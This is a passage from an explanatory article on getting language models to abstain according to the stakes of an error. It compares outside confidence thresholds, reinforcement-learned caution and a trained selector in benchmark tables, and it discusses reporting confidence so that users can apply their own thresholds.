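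3. Convert this raw score into a realistic probability, using questions with known answers.
4. Release the answer only if that probability is above *t*.

Raising *t* can only remove answers, which rules out the reversals that OLMo 3 made when it had to apply the threshold itself.

The table gives averages for 12 versions of small open models on 500 trivia questions. The last two columns show points per hundred questions, on the credit scale, above the score for always abstaining. The perfect selector would release every correct answer and no wrong ones.

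| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy when answering | Gain over always abstaining | Gain of a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The program adjusted coverage as it should, whereas the same models with the "I abstain" line in the prompt answered 7% to 9% of the questions at all three thresholds. But the program achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain at 75% and almost none at 90%, because the raw scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

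These results also depend on step 3. Without it, the models would have scored well below the always-abstain baseline at a threshold of 75%. Moon made the correction with labels from the test questions, but never used an answer's own label to correct it. Someone deploying an assistant would have to collect labels in advance and hope that future questions were similar to the labeled ones.

The two sets of questions were not similar enough when Moon took the labels from TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the failure mentioned earlier. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions, which was too many, evidently because a given raw score meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA. With labels from PopQA and tests on TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which was safer. It still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% and roughly matched it at 75%.

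A correction can need relatively few labels when the questions are similar. For the released OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold, a correction based on 100 labelled questions scored slightly below always abstaining, while one based on 200 scored slightly above. Checking a 99% threshold would take far more labelled questions.

### Training the model or training a judge

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, compares both remedies in the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained four variants of the model by reinforcement learning, with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompts and a score of 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining:

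- Variant A trained on each question at one threshold and compared replies in groups of four.
- Variant B was the same but compared replies in groups of eight.
- Variant C used groups of eight and trained on every question at all three thresholds.
- Variant D had the same prompts as C, but its reward always used 75%, whatever the prompt said.

For the other remedy, the original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers automatically checked them against the accepted answers. They trained a copy of the model, the selector, to predict which answers were right. At test time, the selector scored the original model's answer, and a correction fitted on 500 further questions turned that score into a probability. As a baseline, a filter did the same with the original model's own probability that its answer was true.

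The test used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. It applied thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the variants had not been trained on. The researchers trained each variant and the selector three times. The table gives scores per hundred questions, averaged over both thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
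|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Variant A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.9 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −3.8 |
| Variant B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.1 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.6 |
| Variant C | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Variant D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.7 |
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
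| Original model with selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made all four variants far more cautious than the original model, but it didn't teach them to follow the threshold in the prompt. When that threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points for variant C and by 2.2 points for variant D, whose reward had never depended on the stated threshold. We would expect this if C had mostly learned the average threshold, 75%. C scored higher than D on average, but the difference reversed in one of the three runs, and none of the comparisons between variants was statistically clear.

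Another weakness of the reward was that the threshold affected training only when some of the eight replies to a question were abstentions. Suppose all eight are answers, five right and three wrong. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer receives 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 85%, they receive 0.15 and −0.85. Training compares each reply with the average of the other seven, so at both thresholds a right answer scores 0.43 above that average and a wrong one 0.71 below it.

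The selector did best on TriviaQA, where it beat the filter by 1.8 points per hundred questions (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6) and was ahead in all three runs. It also ranked answers better than the model's own judgement did, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779. The extra labels alone can't explain this, because using them to adjust the filter's scores brought no improvement.

The average error rates make the selector's advantage look slightly larger than it was. At the 85% threshold, the filter released only two answers, so nearly all its errors come from the 65% threshold. At 65%, 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 85%, the selector answered 21% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, which is within the 15% allowed.

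On NQ-Open, the selector again ranked answers better than the filter, but it scored lower than a policy of always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, about a third of its answers were wrong. The probabilities it had learned on TriviaQA were too high for these questions, the same failure that Moon found between TriviaQA and PopQA.

Some of that shortfall comes from the automatic marking, which rejects correct answers that don't match the expected wording. A check of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. Correcting them left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged but raised the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.4 per hundred, so the selector may roughly break even there.

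The selector also took less time to train, at about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours for each reinforcement-learning run. But every answer needs a second step at test time.

### Who supplies the stakes

Both remedies can work for a fixed use with a known penalty. The outside threshold is easier to inspect and change, since an engineer can move it from 75% to 90% without training anything. Reinforced Hesitation did better at high penalties in the one direct comparison, but it needs a separate training run for each new penalty. The results with brevity instructions are also a reason to check whether trained caution persists when the prompt changes.

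A developer with several trained models can also ask them in turn, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first one that answers. On the MATH problems, a sequence of all five models answered 90.0% correctly and 10.0% incorrectly, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. This is useful where errors are harmless, but gives up nearly all the caution. For higher stakes, the developer would have to end the sequence earlier, at a model trained for a suitable penalty.

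Both remedies need someone to supply the penalty for a wrong answer. With an outside threshold, the model only estimates its chance of being right, which is one of the four steps in answering according to the stakes. A person reads the situation and sets the penalty, and a program compares the numbers, so the model doesn't gain the ability to infer the stakes itself.

That is no drawback for a hospital that deploys a reference tool for nurses, since the hospital knows what a wrong dose can do. But a general assistant has no single penalty to apply when it gets the question about grains from a quiz team, a programmer and a nurse. A developer could have the model estimate the penalty in a separate call and pass that figure to the program, though none of these experiments tested this. It might work better than leaving everything to one reply, since Wu, Tam and colleagues found that models weigh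 payoffs better in separate calls. It would also leave a record of the stakes the model assumed.

### Reporting confidence and letting the user decide

An assistant that reports accurate confidence doesn't need to know the stakes, because each person can apply their own threshold to the same reply. If it says that a grain is about 65 milligrams and that it is 80% sure, the quiz team can write the figure down, the programmer can use it, and the nurse can call the pharmacy.

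In the earlier example, 5% of those asking are nurses and the rest are students. If everyone uses the 80% figure correctly, the average score is 0.57 points per query, the same as if the assistant recognised every nurse. But each nurse who uses the answer despite the warning loses 19 points on average. If more than 60% of nurses did so, the assistant would do better to decline every query.

The reader is therefore the weak point, because people adjust too little for the payoffs even when experimenters state them. A program that calls the assistant avoids this problem because it can store the penalty as a setting and compare it with the reported confidence every time.

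A long reply, such as a treatment plan or a mathematical solution, needs more than one confidence score because it may contain one doubtful step among many sound ones. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that replacing individual steps with "I don't know" often made a solution incoherent, so they propose showing the whole solution and highlighting the steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Readers can then see which steps to check, though they are also shown steps that may be wrong.

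A theorem about forecasts supports reporting confidence in general. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating their true probability. Moon, citing Mark Schervish's 1989 work, notes that such rules are weighted averages of the scores a forecast would earn at each threshold. The Brier score weights every threshold equally on the credit scale, as the calculation above did. If one assistant's confidence leads to better decisions than another's at every threshold, that assistant will score better under every proper rule, and every user should prefer it.

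But an assistant can score better on average and still serve some users worse. Suppose it reports 99.5% confidence in answers that are right 98% of the time. The error adds only about 0.0002 to its Brier score, so training with that score as the reward does almost nothing to correct it. The error wouldn't matter to a quiz team, but the nurse, who needs 99%, would use those answers and lose an average of 1 point on each, when calling the pharmacy would lose nothing. Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried a reward that gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which penalises such errors more heavily. A developer who chooses those weights is again deciding whose stakes matter most, this time during training.
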